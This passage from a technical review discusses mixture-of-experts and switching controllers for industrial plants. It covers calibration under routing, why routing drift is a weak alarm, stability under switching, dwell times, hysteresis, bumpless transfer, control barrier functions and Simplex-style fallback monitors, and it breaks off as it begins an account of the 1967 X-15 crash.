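Some learned components output a probability, such as the chance that a reactor will exceed 85 °C in the next ten minutes, and a fallback rule may depend on it. The component is calibrated if events it gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026) proved in *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* that the type of routing affects whether calibration holds when operating conditions change.

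If the router sends each input to a single expert, and each expert is calibrated on its own inputs, a month with more start-ups changes how often each expert is used but not how reliable it is. Soft mixing does not guarantee this, because errors in different blends of experts can cancel out. For example, a model might give a 20% chance of overheating for every start-up, when the true figure is 30% after a cold night and 10% after a mild one. If the records contain equal numbers of both, 20% matches the overall rate. In a winter when three in four start-ups follow a cold night, the true rate is 25%.

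Engineers can test whether a routed system's predictions will stay calibrated next season by grouping recorded predictions by probability and mode, then comparing each group with what happened. They then repeat the comparison with more weight on the conditions expected next season. If the gap between predicted and observed rates grows, that is a warning sign. Measuring a true rate near 20% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 independent predictions. The test also covers only conditions that are already in the records. If a heat exchanger fouls and the same readings now lead to a different outcome, even single-expert routing can lose its calibration.

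Wong and colleagues tested soft mixtures of four experts. On images that people found hard to classify, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.281. Calibrating each expert separately cut it only to 0.262. Training with extra weight on high-loss examples cut it to 0.074, but accuracy on all images fell from 92.0% to 90.4%, and the gap on all images grew from 0.055 to 0.090. On online comments that mentioned identity groups, the same training cut the gap from 0.108 to 0.037 with no loss of accuracy.

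A single network without a router had almost the same gap on the hard images, 0.276, so the experiments don't show that soft mixing caused the poor calibration. The proof shows that the problem can occur, but a plant owner would have to measure how large it is.

For a predicted temperature, the equivalent check is whether a 90% prediction interval contains the true value nine times in ten. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Mixture-of-Experts Gating Similarity* builds such intervals from past errors, counting an error more heavily if the router's weights at the time were similar to its current ones. This could give start-ups a wider interval than steady running without anyone labelling the modes. But if the router confuses the two modes, the method will mix their errors, so the engineer should still check the intervals separately in each mode.

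### Why a change in routing is a poor alarm

A change in a router's normal choices may not be enough, on its own, to justify an alarm. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, tested whether such changes indicate failure in language models made by combining the parameters of several specialised models. In three model families, merging changed between 26.5% and 54.3% of expert selections, mostly because the router's inputs had changed rather than the router itself.

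The combined outputs barely changed direction even though the experts that swapped places had little in common, so different experts can add up to much the same result. Cosine similarity is 1 for two outputs that point the same way and 0 for two that are unrelated. It averaged 0.896 to 0.976 between the old and new mixtures, depending on the model and merging method. Even for the most similar pair of experts in each swap, it averaged only 0.041 to 0.096.

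The size of a routing change predicted no better than chance whether the old routing would have improved the next-token prediction. Restoring the old routing throughout didn't reliably improve the models' answers to science questions either.

That doesn't prove routing changes are harmless. When Wang and colleagues deliberately scrambled the router's scores in 4 of a model's 16 layers, restoring the correct routing raised accuracy by 12.5 to 14.8 percentage points, and by 26.6 to 32.8 points when all 16 layers were scrambled. With one layer scrambled, the test found no reliable effect, so it could also have missed a small natural fault.

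Cosine similarity is the wrong measure for comparing commands to a single valve because it ignores their size. Openings of 20% and 60% have a cosine similarity of 1. An engineer should compare the commands in percentage points of opening and the resulting temperatures in degrees.

The monitor should base its alarms on the command and the plant's response, and engineers should use the routing log to find the cause. If the router selects different experts but the command and temperature stay as expected, the change can wait for a routine review. If the temperature drifts from its prediction while the router keeps selecting the same expert, the plant or the expert has changed, and an alarm based only on routing would miss it.

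The router's uncertainty is also a weak signal that a question is unfamiliar. In *Variational Routing*, the spread of the router's weights helped distinguish unfamiliar questions from familiar ones, but it ranked a random unfamiliar question as more uncertain than a random familiar one only 65% of the time. A router designed to estimate its own uncertainty raised this to 75%. At either rate, an alarm based on uncertainty would raise many false alarms or miss many unfamiliar questions.

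### Repairs that keep the learned router

Smoothing deals with jumps in the output when experts' scores tie. In the method from Tran Huu and colleagues, an unselected expert starts to contribute when its score is within a distance ε of the last selected expert's score. In the simplest version, if its score is m below that score, the method multiplies its usual weight by 1 − m/ε. This factor rises from 0 when m = ε to 1 at a tie, so the output no longer jumps.

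With top-1 routing and ε = 0.4, the reactor's valve would open 32% at T = 0.5, 40% at the tie and 48% at T = 0.6, instead of jumping from 20% to 60%. The valve would move only between T = 0.45 and T = 0.65, making the average slope there five times as steep as with soft mixing. A temperature wobble of 0.005 would move the valve by about one point. The researchers also tried turning smoothing off before use, which kept part of the accuracy gain but would bring back the jump on a plant.

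Robust training aims to reduce the damage from misrouting. Teng and colleagues gave more training weight to experts with high losses, which reduced the loss under forced misrouting from 7.249 to 7.071. The damage was only 4.3% smaller, and the misrouted model was still nearly useless. A plant team could go further and train every expert on some data from the other modes, so that even the expert for steady running would open the coolant valve fully when the reactor overheats, but this would make the experts less specialised.

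Rare modes make this harder because the team has to reuse the same few records. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found that small language models with experts began to get worse after four passes through the same text, while dense models with the same number of active parameters could be trained for eight without getting worse. By 32 passes, the dense models performed better than the ones with experts. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, largely fixed this. The safe number of passes for plant data could be very different.

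A third repair uses more experts when the router is unsure. In *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026) add experts in order of weight until their total weight reaches a threshold, then add up to two more if the chosen experts disagree. This can create new jumps. With a threshold of 0.5, the reactor's start-up expert acts alone at T = 0.51, but at T = 0.52 its weight falls below 0.5, the steady-running expert is added, and the valve goes from 20% to 39%. The rule also fails when the router gives the wrong expert a high weight. In the overheated reactor, the steady-running expert has 82% of the weight and would act alone, so the rule would have no second expert to check it against.

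| Repair | Reported gain | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing near ties (Tran Huu and colleagues) | Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 35.5 to 34.4 | 2.5 experts per token on average, instead of 2 |
| Robust training (Teng and colleagues) | Average benchmark score rose from 0.663 to 0.677 | No slowdown in training, but the busiest experts' loss rose by 0.4% |
| More experts when unsure (Saliencro and colleagues) | Accuracy rose from 86.0% to 86.5%, or stayed the same with 12% fewer experts | A sort and a disagreement check for each token |
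| Router that estimates its uncertainty (*Variational Routing*) | Calibration error fell from 0.252 to 0.015 | About 1% more computation, and accuracy fell from 74.6% to 74.0% |
| Retraining only the last router (*When Are Experts Misrouted?*) | Small improvement on competition maths | Trial runs of alternative routes during training |

All the figures in the table come from language models. The gains are modest except in calibration, and none measures what a plant owner cares about most, such as valve movement, peak temperature or time outside limits. The tests in this section would have to measure those before and after each repair.

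Replacing or retraining an expert can also disrupt a router tuned to the old one. In *Route, Communicate, and Reason* (2026), a study of cooperating language-model agents, swapping one agent for another invalidated the fitted routing thresholds. Accuracy dropped by 18 points without a correction for the new agent's outputs. The correction needed only 64 sample queries, but someone has to know to apply it.

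### Replacing the router with a mode rule

The simplest repair is to replace the learned router with a short rule. Many plants already run start-up and shutdown as programmed sequences, so the rule can depend on which sequence is active. It can select the shutdown expert during the shutdown sequence, the start-up expert until the feed and temperature have settled, and the steady-running expert the rest of the time. This would put the reactor's unused shutdown expert to use and let the engineers choose which expert handles the overheated reactor. They can read the rule and test every branch. Because only one expert acts at a time, Wong and colleagues' result for single-expert routing also applies.

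The rule works only if a measurement identifies the mode, so it wouldn't have helped the simulated racing car, which had no signal for a wet patch. The experts also have to train on the modes the rule uses, because experts that specialised under a learned router may have divided the work differently. Pandey's model, trained with the correct regime labels, showed that even perfect labels don't guarantee good experts.

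None of these studies compares a mode rule with a learned router on a working plant. For a reactor with three well-defined modes, the rule is the better starting point, and a learned router should have to beat it in the simulator first. The case for soft mixing or a smoothed router is stronger where modes blend gradually or are not measured directly. A mode rule switches abruptly from one expert to another, so it also needs protection against rapid switching.

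## Switching between controllers without destabilising the plant

A controller that switches between experts can destabilise a plant even when every expert is stable on its own, whether a learned router or a mode rule does the switching. Control engineers have known this for decades and have several remedies. The most common ones limit how often the controller may switch, which also slows its response when the plant really has changed mode.

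### Two stable experts that are unstable together

Suppose a plant has two measurements, temperature and pressure, and x holds their deviations from target in suitable units. In one step, the plant and the active expert together turn x into Mx, where M depends on the expert:

M₁ = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]]

M₂ = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]

Expert 1 halves the temperature and pressure deviations but also adds twice the pressure deviation to the temperature. Expert 2 does the same with the two measurements swapped. Deviations eventually die out if all the eigenvalues of an expert's matrix are smaller than 1 in size. Both matrices have eigenvalues of 0.5, so either expert alone brings the plant back to its targets.

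Now start with the temperature on target and the pressure 1 unit off. The table gives the size of the combined deviation (the square root of the sum of squares) under three ways of using the experts:

| Step | Expert 1 only | Alternating 1 and 2 | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 4.37 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 9.25 | 2.39 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 19.59 | 3.58 |
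| 5 | 0.63 | 41.48 | 5.37 |

Expert 1 makes things worse before it makes them better. Its first step turns a pressure deviation of 1 into a temperature deviation of 2, which it would then shrink if it stayed in charge. But if expert 2 takes over at that moment, it doubles the temperature deviation and adds it to the pressure, which is now 4.25 units off. Two alternating steps multiply the state by

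M₂M₁ = [[0.25, 1], [1, 4.25]]

The larger eigenvalue of this matrix is 4.49, so the worst-case deviation grows about four and a half times every two steps.

Soft mixing doesn't fix this by itself. The plant and experts are linear here, so blending the commands equally also blends the matrices equally, giving [[0.5, 1], [1, 0.5]]. That matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.5, so the deviation grows by half at every step even without switching. Any fixed blend that gives each expert more than about 7% of the weight is unstable.

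A blend that passes this test can still be unsafe when its weights change. If the 2s in the matrices were 0.9, the equal blend would be stable, with a largest eigenvalue of 0.95, but alternating the experts would still increase the worst-case deviation by 26% every two steps. A soft router can come close to alternating if its weights swing from one expert to the other. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) states that, for linear systems that move in discrete steps, stability under every switching sequence is equivalent to stability under every sequence of blends. A soft router with unrestricted weights therefore needs the same proof as a hard switch.

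### A common Lyapunov function

The strongest remedy is to find a common Lyapunov function, a single measure of deviation that every expert reduces at every step. If one exists, the order and timing of the switches can't destabilise the plant, because the measure falls whichever expert is active.

No such function exists for M₁ and M₂, since alternating them makes the state grow. If the 2s were 0.5, either expert would cut the combined deviation to at most 81% of its size at each step, and the router could safely switch at any step. In this example, the sum of squares always falls when that value is below 0.75, and alternation is unstable when it is above 0.75.

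*Stability of switched systems*, by Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse, gives a condition that guarantees a common Lyapunov function for linear systems in continuous time. The condition depends on how much the order of matrix multiplication matters, as measured by differences such as AB − BA. In the simplest case, all these differences are zero. M₁ and M₂ are far from that case, because M₂M₁ has the 4.25 in the pressure row and M₁M₂ has it in the temperature row.

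Design becomes harder because engineers may have to make each expert less aggressive or retrain it until all of them reduce the same measure. For neural experts, a verifier would have to check that every expert reduces this measure over the whole operating range, and such tools still handle only small networks. Shorten and colleagues point to results showing that, even for linear systems, some versions of the stability question are computationally intractable and others are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case.

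Engineers can avoid this if only the controller switches and the plant stays the same. Morse and Hespanha (2002), in *Switching between stabilizing controllers*, showed that any family of linear controllers that each stabilise the same linear plant can be rebuilt so that no switching sequence destabilises it. Each rebuilt controller behaves as before when it runs alone, but it has a different internal memory. Rebuilding the controllers requires a model of the plant, so the guarantee doesn't cover a plant that changes operating mode, and such changes are usually why a plant has several experts.

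### Minimum time between switches

In *Control Using Logic-Based Switching*, Morse (1995) divides supervising several controllers into scheduling, deciding when to switch, and routing, deciding which controller to use next. A top-k router does only the routing, and repeats it at every step. Engineers can add scheduling by setting a dwell time, a minimum period for which each selected expert must stay active.

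In the two-matrix example, running either expert for five steps shrinks any deviation to at most 0.63 of its original size. The deviation therefore dies out if each expert stays in control for at least five steps at a time. A four-step minimum is not quite enough, because switching every four steps makes the worst-case deviation grow by 0.8% every eight steps. Even with a five-step minimum, the deviation can roughly double just after a switch, so the plant must run far enough inside its limits to allow for that.

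For a general linear system, engineers can give each expert its own Lyapunov function. Suppose the active expert's function falls at a rate of at least 2λ₀, and changing to another expert's function can multiply the value by at most μ. The fall outweighs the jumps if the time between switches is longer than

τ = ln μ / (2λ₀)

With μ = 10 and λ₀ = 0.05 per minute, that is 23 minutes. The figure is cautious because it is based on the worst jump at every switch.

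A strict minimum forbids two quick switches even after hours of calm. In 1999, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that limiting the average is enough for linear systems, if the average is long enough. The number of switches between times t₀ and t has to satisfy

N ≤ N₀ + (t − t₀)/τ

where N₀ allows for an occasional burst. With N₀ = 5 and τ = 20 minutes, the controller may switch up to eight times in an hour, but no more than five of those switches may come in quick succession. But engineers can't simply reuse a figure they calculated for a strict minimum. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give a counterexample in which a time that is safe as a minimum isn't safe as an average.

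The main drawback of a dwell time is that it can keep the wrong expert in charge. Suppose the plant changes mode just after a switch, and the temperature error grows by 20% a step under the wrong expert. In five steps, an error of 2 degrees becomes about 5 degrees. At the 180-second time step of the Darmstadt heating controller, five steps would take 15 minutes. Hespanha and Morse warn that the delay can do much more harm in nonlinear systems, where the state may grow without bound before the dwell time ends.

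Unequal waiting times can remove much of this delay. Suppose expert 2 is the cautious one, and the controller may switch to it after a single step of expert 1. That step can multiply the deviation by up to 2.12, but six steps of expert 2 shrink it to at most 0.38 of its size, so a full cycle leaves less than 81% of the original deviation. The controller must then keep expert 2 for six steps instead of five. This doesn't help if the plant suddenly needs expert 1, so engineers have to decide which delay is less dangerous.

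### Hysteresis

Hysteresis uses a margin instead of a timer, so a new expert takes over only when it is better than the active one by a set amount. In the reactor example at a feed flow of 0.4, the start-up and steady-running experts tie at T = 0.55. With a margin of 0.2, the steady-running expert takes over at T = 0.60 and the start-up expert takes back control at T = 0.50. Sensor noise of 0.005 will almost never move the reading across that band.

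This stops noise from causing rapid switching, but the plant can still cycle. The steady-running expert opens the coolant valve to 60%, which may cool the reactor to 0.50. The start-up expert then closes the valve to 20%, the reactor warms to 0.60, and the cycle repeats. A wider band slows the cycle but increases the temperature swings.

Hespanha and Morse base the choice on how well each expert's model of the plant has predicted recent measurements. Each model accumulates its squared prediction errors, while old errors fade at a rate of 2λ. The controller switches to a new expert only if

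(1 + h) × the new expert's accumulated error ≤ the active expert's accumulated error

where h sets the margin. With m experts, this logic guarantees an average time between switches of at least ln(1 + h)/(2λm), apart from an initial allowance. They prove that every signal in the system stays bounded under any bounded noise and disturbance, provided that λ is small enough compared with ln(1 + h). Earlier proofs had relied on the switching eventually stopping, which it generally doesn't in a noisy plant. This proof assumes a linear plant that exactly matches one of the models. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, later relaxed that assumption with a logic that covers a continuous range of possible plants and tolerates small modelling errors.

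An invented case with two experts shows the price. The right model has an average squared error of 1 and the wrong one 9, and old errors fade at 2% a minute. The plant has been in one mode for a long time when it changes to the other:

| Margin h | Guaranteed average time between switches | Delay before the right expert takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 35 minutes |
| 1 | 17 minutes | 62 minutes |
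| 3 | 35 minutes | 104 minutes |

Even with no margin, the delay is 35 minutes, because the old model's good record has to fade first. Making errors fade ten times as fast would cut every delay to a tenth, but it would do the same to the guaranteed time between switches. Engineers can avoid this trade-off only with better evidence, such as a sensor that detects the mode directly or models whose predictions differ more.

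### Bumpless transfer

A switch can also upset the plant because of what the new controller remembers. The integral term in a PID controller can go on adding up error while another controller is in charge. Suppose the active controller holds a valve at 40%. The controller about to take over computes

u = 30 + 2(e + I/10)

where e is the present error of 1 degree and I is its integral, in degree-minutes. If I has drifted up to 100 while the controller was idle, the valve will jump to 52%. Bumpless transfer avoids the jump by setting I to 40 at the moment of the switch. The new controller then starts at exactly 40% and moves the valve from there.

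Morse describes a neater arrangement in which all the controllers share one internal state, since only one of them acts at a time. No idle controller then has a signal that can grow without limit. The command also stays continuous at a switch if every controller responds equally strongly to an instant change in the measurement. Hespanha and Morse put a single integrator after the switch, so that each controller sets the valve's speed instead of its position. Switching controllers then changes the speed without making the position jump.

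Neural experts often have no integral term to reset. Engineers can instead add the difference between the old and new commands to the new expert's output and let that offset fade over a few minutes. If an expert uses a history of recent measurements, it also has to receive them while it is idle, or it will start with a history that is empty or out of date.

A smooth handover does not make the switching stable. In the two-matrix example, no reset makes the temperature or pressure jump, yet both grow without limit. A smooth handover can also be the wrong choice in an emergency. If the shutdown expert commands full cooling, a fading offset holds back some of the coolant when the reactor needs it. The changeover to that expert should therefore skip the smoothing, as should a handover to a fallback controller when the plant is already close to a limit.

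### What recent expert-based controllers do

SAC-MoE, from November 2025, relies on training. D'Souza and colleagues first showed that switching can fail even with perfect routing if the experts haven't been trained to work together. They trained one driving policy for each of two kinds of vehicle dynamics, then ran a simulated vehicle through an area that contained both. The switching controller always had the true mode and picked the matching policy. In the worst case, the vehicle still got stuck at a boundary because each policy kept steering it back into the other's area.

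SAC-MoE trains its router and four experts together, in environments where the surface changes during a run. It turns the measurements into several vectors, sends each vector to two experts and combines the results, so switching one expert affects only part of what determines the command. Training includes a small penalty for sending everything to the same experts, and 95% of the time it returns to the conditions with the worst recent results.

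In 200 simulated races with low, medium and high friction on the same track, SAC-MoE crashed in 40%. A single network crashed in 73%, or 66% when it was given the surface as an input, and the controller that switched between separately trained policies crashed in every race. The choice of training conditions mattered as much as the experts, since SAC-MoE also crashed in every race when it trained on all conditions equally often.

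In tests on a simulated walking robot, this robustness also reduced performance on ordinary high-friction ground. On ground that mixed friction values of 0.05 and 0.5, SAC-MoE walked 24.2 metres, compared with 6.3 for the switching controller and 14.4 for a single network that was told the friction. On ordinary high-friction ground, SAC-MoE walked 32.5 metres and the switching controller 39.5. D'Souza and colleagues say their policy is more conservative than it needs to be because it can't tell which surface is coming next.

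*RPG*, from April 2026, trains its experts to handle switches and also smooths the blending of their commands. Its four experts make a humanoid robot punch, jump, kick and swing a sword. During training, the software randomly interrupts one expert and hands the robot to another in whatever posture it is in, sometimes also skipping ahead in the reference motion. *RPG* then freezes the experts and trains a network to blend their commands, with separate weights for the upper and lower body. This network's training includes a penalty that grows with the square of the change in joint torque from one step to the next.

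The team tried each of the 16 possible transitions 20 times. Switching between ordinary experts succeeded in 39% of trials on average, with rates from 5% to 65% for individual transitions. *RPG* succeeded in 81%, with rates from 70% to 95%. These success rates don't separate the effect of the random interruptions from that of the blending, but the smoothness results do. Average joint acceleration around a transition fell by only 2% with the retrained experts alone, but by 13% once the blending network was added. Two of the 16 transitions, both ending in a punch, were rougher than with ordinary switching. The method also worked on a physical robot, but a changeover that fails about one time in five would hardly be acceptable in a plant.

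The February 2026 argument for soft mixing comes from a different problem, searching for a controller before it runs. In *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts*, Ubukata, Wang and colleagues (2026) test their method on finding rules that keep landing aircraft from colliding. Each expert suggests which part of an enormous set of possible situations the search should explore next. Ubukata and colleagues argue that picking one expert is risky because a wrong pick can ruin the whole search, whereas in a mixture the other experts can keep a crucial option under consideration.

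Sixty experts were trained on small problems, and mixtures of one to six were then tested on 225 problems with up to 15 aircraft and 15 altitude levels. A problem counted as solved if the search found a valid controller within 10,000 steps. The mixtures solved more problems than any single expert, and most of the gain came from the first two or three experts.

This is good evidence for mixing in a search, but it doesn't carry over to a valve, because a search can explore a second option if the first fails, while a blended command acts directly on the plant. Ubukata and colleagues also calculate the weights once and keep them fixed throughout each search. They suggest that adapting the weights during the search might work better, but warn that the weights could oscillate. Fixed weights would also remove the switching from a plant controller, but the equal blend of M₁ and M₂ is unstable even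 then.

None of these three papers proves that its mixture keeps a physical process stable. The search by Ubukata and colleagues produces a controller that meets a formal specification, but the guarantee is about which events can occur, and it comes from the search procedure rather than the mixture. Agyei and Sarhadi, whose three-expert controller blends its commands softly, say that formal stability guarantees remain an open challenge. In one of their simulations, it kept two masses joined by a spring under control when a tight actuator limit made a conventional controller diverge, which is encouraging but is only one test of one system.

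The classical results could cover learned experts if engineers added a dwell time or hysteresis and found a Lyapunov function for each expert. Until they can do that, the best substitute is to search in a simulator for switching patterns that destabilise the plant. The tester forces the experts to alternate at every step, then every two steps, every three and so on, and also tries irregular patterns. The runs have to be long because switching between M₁ and M₂ every four steps adds only about 8% to the deviation in 80 steps, which would be easy to mistake for noise.

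## Limits, fallbacks and independent protection while the controller runs

Engineers can't test a learned controller for every condition it will meet on the plant, so they add layers of protection that act while it runs. The innermost layer checks each command before it reaches a valve or heater. The outermost is often a spring-loaded valve that contains no software.

A hypothetical hot-water tank shows how the inner guards work. The water must stay below 85 °C. A learned controller sets the heater's power every three minutes. At full power, the tank warms by 1 °C a minute when nobody is drawing hot water.

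### Limits on commands

The simplest guard forces each command into a fixed range and limits how far the command may move in one step. If the heater is at 40% and the largest allowed step is 10 points, a request for 90% becomes 50%. This works even if the network outputs nonsense, as long as the limiter runs outside the network and the heater carries out the command it receives. However, an output that isn't a number, such as the result of dividing zero by zero, can pass a badly written range check because software treats "greater than" and "less than" comparisons with it as false.

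In the chiller trials, Luo and colleagues could guarantee that their agent's commands stayed within set limits because it considered only commands that did. For example, chiller temperature setpoints had to lie between 40 and 52 °F and could change by only a limited amount in each five-minute step. The building's management system then ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it on. Engineers using such a system should log the altered command, or the model will learn the effects of commands that the equipment never received.

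A permitted command can still lead to an unsafe state. Capping the heater at half power slows the heating, but the tank would still go from 70 to 85 °C in half an hour. A limit on the rate of change can cause harm by delaying a correction. If power can change by only 10 percentage points per step, a heater at full power takes 27 minutes to switch off and warms the tank by another 13.5 °C in that time, so even a tank at 72 °C would overshoot. For this tank, the limit should apply only to increases in power. The choice is harder for a vessel that could overheat but would also crack if it cooled too fast.

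### Rejecting commands that a model predicts will break a limit

The chiller agent had a second guard for its 24 limits on later measurements, such as water temperatures. For each candidate action, ten networks predicted the highest value that a measurement would reach over the next 15 minutes (or the lowest, for a lower limit). The agent kept the action only if

μ + σ ≤ limit

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. The rule is stricter where the networks disagree. With a limit of 45 °F, a predicted peak of 44.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4 passes, but a lower predicted peak of 44.1 with a standard deviation of 1.2 fails.

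This is much weaker than a limit on the command itself. If σ were the true standard deviation of the prediction error, and the errors were normally distributed, an action that only just passed would break the limit 16% of the time. Bloor and colleagues write such a requirement as P(x ∈ X) ≥ 1 − δ, meaning that at each step the state x must be in the safe set X with probability at least 1 − δ. Even δ = 0.01 allows about three violations a day with five-minute steps. The chiller sites could tolerate some violations, but a pressure limit on a vessel needs a stronger guarantee.

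The standard deviation also measures only how much the ten networks' predictions differ. The networks had the same design and learned from the same data, so they could all make the same error. Searching for the action that uses the least energy makes such errors more dangerous. The chiller agent examined up to 100,000 candidates at each step. If 1,000 of them would break a limit and the filter missed 1% of those, ten would get through. Where breaking the limit saves energy, those ten are likely to rank near the top. Engineers should therefore measure the filter's error rate on the actions the agent finally chooses, which can be much higher than its error rate on all candidates.

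Sometimes the filter rejects every possible action. When this happened on the chillers, the rule-based controller took over. That works well if two rules conflict and the plant itself is fine. But the filter may also reject every action because none can stop the plant from exceeding a limit, and the rule-based controller would then take over too late to help.

The 2026 digital-twin system from Zhang and colleagues filters whole policies instead of single commands, choosing from a store of policies trained by different methods. Its expert review suits policy changes better than a stream of individual commands, which would soon overwhelm the reviewers. Zhang and colleagues developed the system partly because operators had become warier of AI. In an industry survey they cite, the share of respondents who trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

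### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly the plant may approach a boundary. It is a formula h(x) that is positive when the plant is safely inside its limits, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For the tank, h = 85 − T, where T is the temperature. The guard allows only actions that satisfy

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x)

where x_next is the state after the next step and γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. With γ = 0.2, one step may use up no more than a fifth of the remaining room. At least 0.8ⁿ of the original room is left after n steps, so a tank that starts below 85 °C never goes above it.

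If p is the heater's power as a fraction of its maximum, one step warms the tank by 3p degrees. The condition then becomes p ≤ γ(85 − T)/3, which gives these limits:

| Tank temperature | Maximum power, γ = 0.2 | Maximum power, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 100% | 100% |
| 75 °C | 67% | 100% |
| 80 °C | 33% | 100% |
| 84 °C | 7% | 33% |

The guard leaves smaller requests alone and cuts larger ones to the maximum. A small γ makes the controller slow down early, so the tank stores heat more slowly than it could, but it protects better against errors in the plant model. If the real heater is 10% stronger than the model assumes, then with γ = 1 a tank at 82 °C can reach 85.3 °C in one step. With γ = 0.2, each step uses 22% of the remaining room instead of 20%, and the tank still never reaches the limit.

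A small γ doesn't help if the model leaves out a source of heat. Suppose hot water returning from the network adds 0.5 °C per step. A tank that starts at 80 °C and heats at the maximum power the guard allows will pass 85 °C on the fifth step. The guard then switches the heater off, but the tank keeps warming. Adding the missing heat to the model changes the condition to 3p + 0.5 ≤ 0.2(85 − T). Above 82.5 °C, no heater setting satisfies it, not even zero power, so the plant needs another action, such as dumping heat.

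A proof of safety therefore has to show that a permitted action exists in every state the guard treats as safe, which is often harder than writing down the limit. For example, if the heating element stays hot after it switches off, 85 − T is the wrong formula, because a tank at 84 °C with a hot element will exceed 85 °C whatever the controller does. The function also has to subtract the temperature rise that the element will still cause after it switches off.

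### A monitor with a fallback controller

Engineers may not be able to find a good barrier function, but they often have an older controller they trust. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, a design built around that idea to make software upgrades less risky. In one of the paper's examples, a research department improved a product's yield on a pilot plant, but the line manager blocked the change because the last edit to the control code had stopped the whole process.

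In Simplex, a new, unproven controller runs the plant while a monitor watches and a simple, trusted controller stands by. Sha and colleagues divide the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (damage or injury) and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller early enough for it to return the plant to an operational state.

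In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) points out that the monitor only has to check that the state resulting from a command would still be within the stability margin, and reject the command if it might not be. It doesn't need to decide whether the command is correct, which may be impossible. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should always stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

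The fallback also needs protection from the software it is meant to replace. In the 1995 design, the trusted unit handles all communication between the untrusted program and the rest of the system. It can also run at a higher processor priority, so an untrusted program stuck in a loop can't use up the trusted unit's processor time. Sha also proposes putting the trusted controller on its own programmable chip, out of reach of operating-system faults. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* likewise designs hardware and software together to remove large classes of bugs.

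The backup design in TR 5469 works in a similar way. Myklebust and colleagues suggest that a person should supervise and switch to the backup, while a separate component monitors the model. A person may be too slow to make that switch, but is well placed to decide when to return control to the learned controller.

### Setting the trip point

The monitor has to act before the plant reaches its limit, because the temperature keeps rising until the next check and then until the fallback takes effect. In the tank, the monitor checks every three minutes, and the fallback needs four minutes to stop the rise. The latest safe trip point is

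limit − fastest rise × (time between checks + time for the fallback to act)

= 85 − 1 × (3 + 4) = 78 °C

In the worst case, a check reads 77.9 °C and the learned controller carries on. The next check reads 80.9 °C and triggers the handover, and the temperature peaks at 84.9 °C.

The trip point depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Trip point |
|---|---|
| None | 78 °C |
| The thermometer may read 1 °C low | 77 °C |
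| The monitor checks every 10 seconds | 80.8 °C |
| Three computers vote, which can take 6 minutes | 75 °C |
| The fallback needs 8 minutes instead of 4 | 74 °C |

The change in the third row is usually the easiest improvement, because a simple monitor can run much more often than the policy. The fourth row uses a result from Sha and colleagues. When three computers monitor one another, the majority can remove a faulty leader within twice the longest sampling period after a violation becomes detectable. Voting protects against a broken computer, but here it narrows the operating range by three degrees.

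The Darmstadt heating network used a simpler rule, described by Lademann and colleagues. The rule-based controller took over when the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left the range of 45 to 85 °C during production, or 40 to 85 °C when only the building needed heat. With the invented tank's delays, a handover at 85 °C could let the water reach 92 °C. They don't give the fastest rise or the temperature at which damage would begin, so the rule may have left enough margin. It gave less protection against poor supply, because the middle of the tank could fall to 45 °C before the fallback acted, although the production target at the top was 70 °C.

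The learned controller at Darmstadt resumed automatically once the temperature was back in range. This keeps the plant running without an operator, but a policy that caused the problem may cause it again, and the two controllers can then swap repeatedly. A dwell time or hysteresis would slow the swapping, but should delay only the learned controller's return, never the handover to the fallback. After a second handover in a day, for example, the fallback could keep control until somebody finds the cause. Sha and colleagues' procedure for installing new software would also work for the return, with the controller first running on live data with its output disconnected and taking over only when that output has settled.

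A fallback can also fail because the plant has changed. In the tank, scale on a heat exchanger could double the fallback's response time, and the 78 °C trip point would then be four degrees too high. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adapts Simplex to physical faults that alter the plant's dynamics. A second monitor estimates the uncertainty in the plant and can trigger the handover even if the state is still within its limits. Its fallback is also more tolerant of such faults. Using the fallback regularly helps to reveal these problems. The chiller trials, for example, ran the old controller every other day, which also tested it.

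### The X-15 crash

A 1967 accident involving an X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, shows what can happen when a handover is incomplete. The third X-15 built, which had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, broke up in a dive on 15 November, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), no other aerospace flight accident had killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

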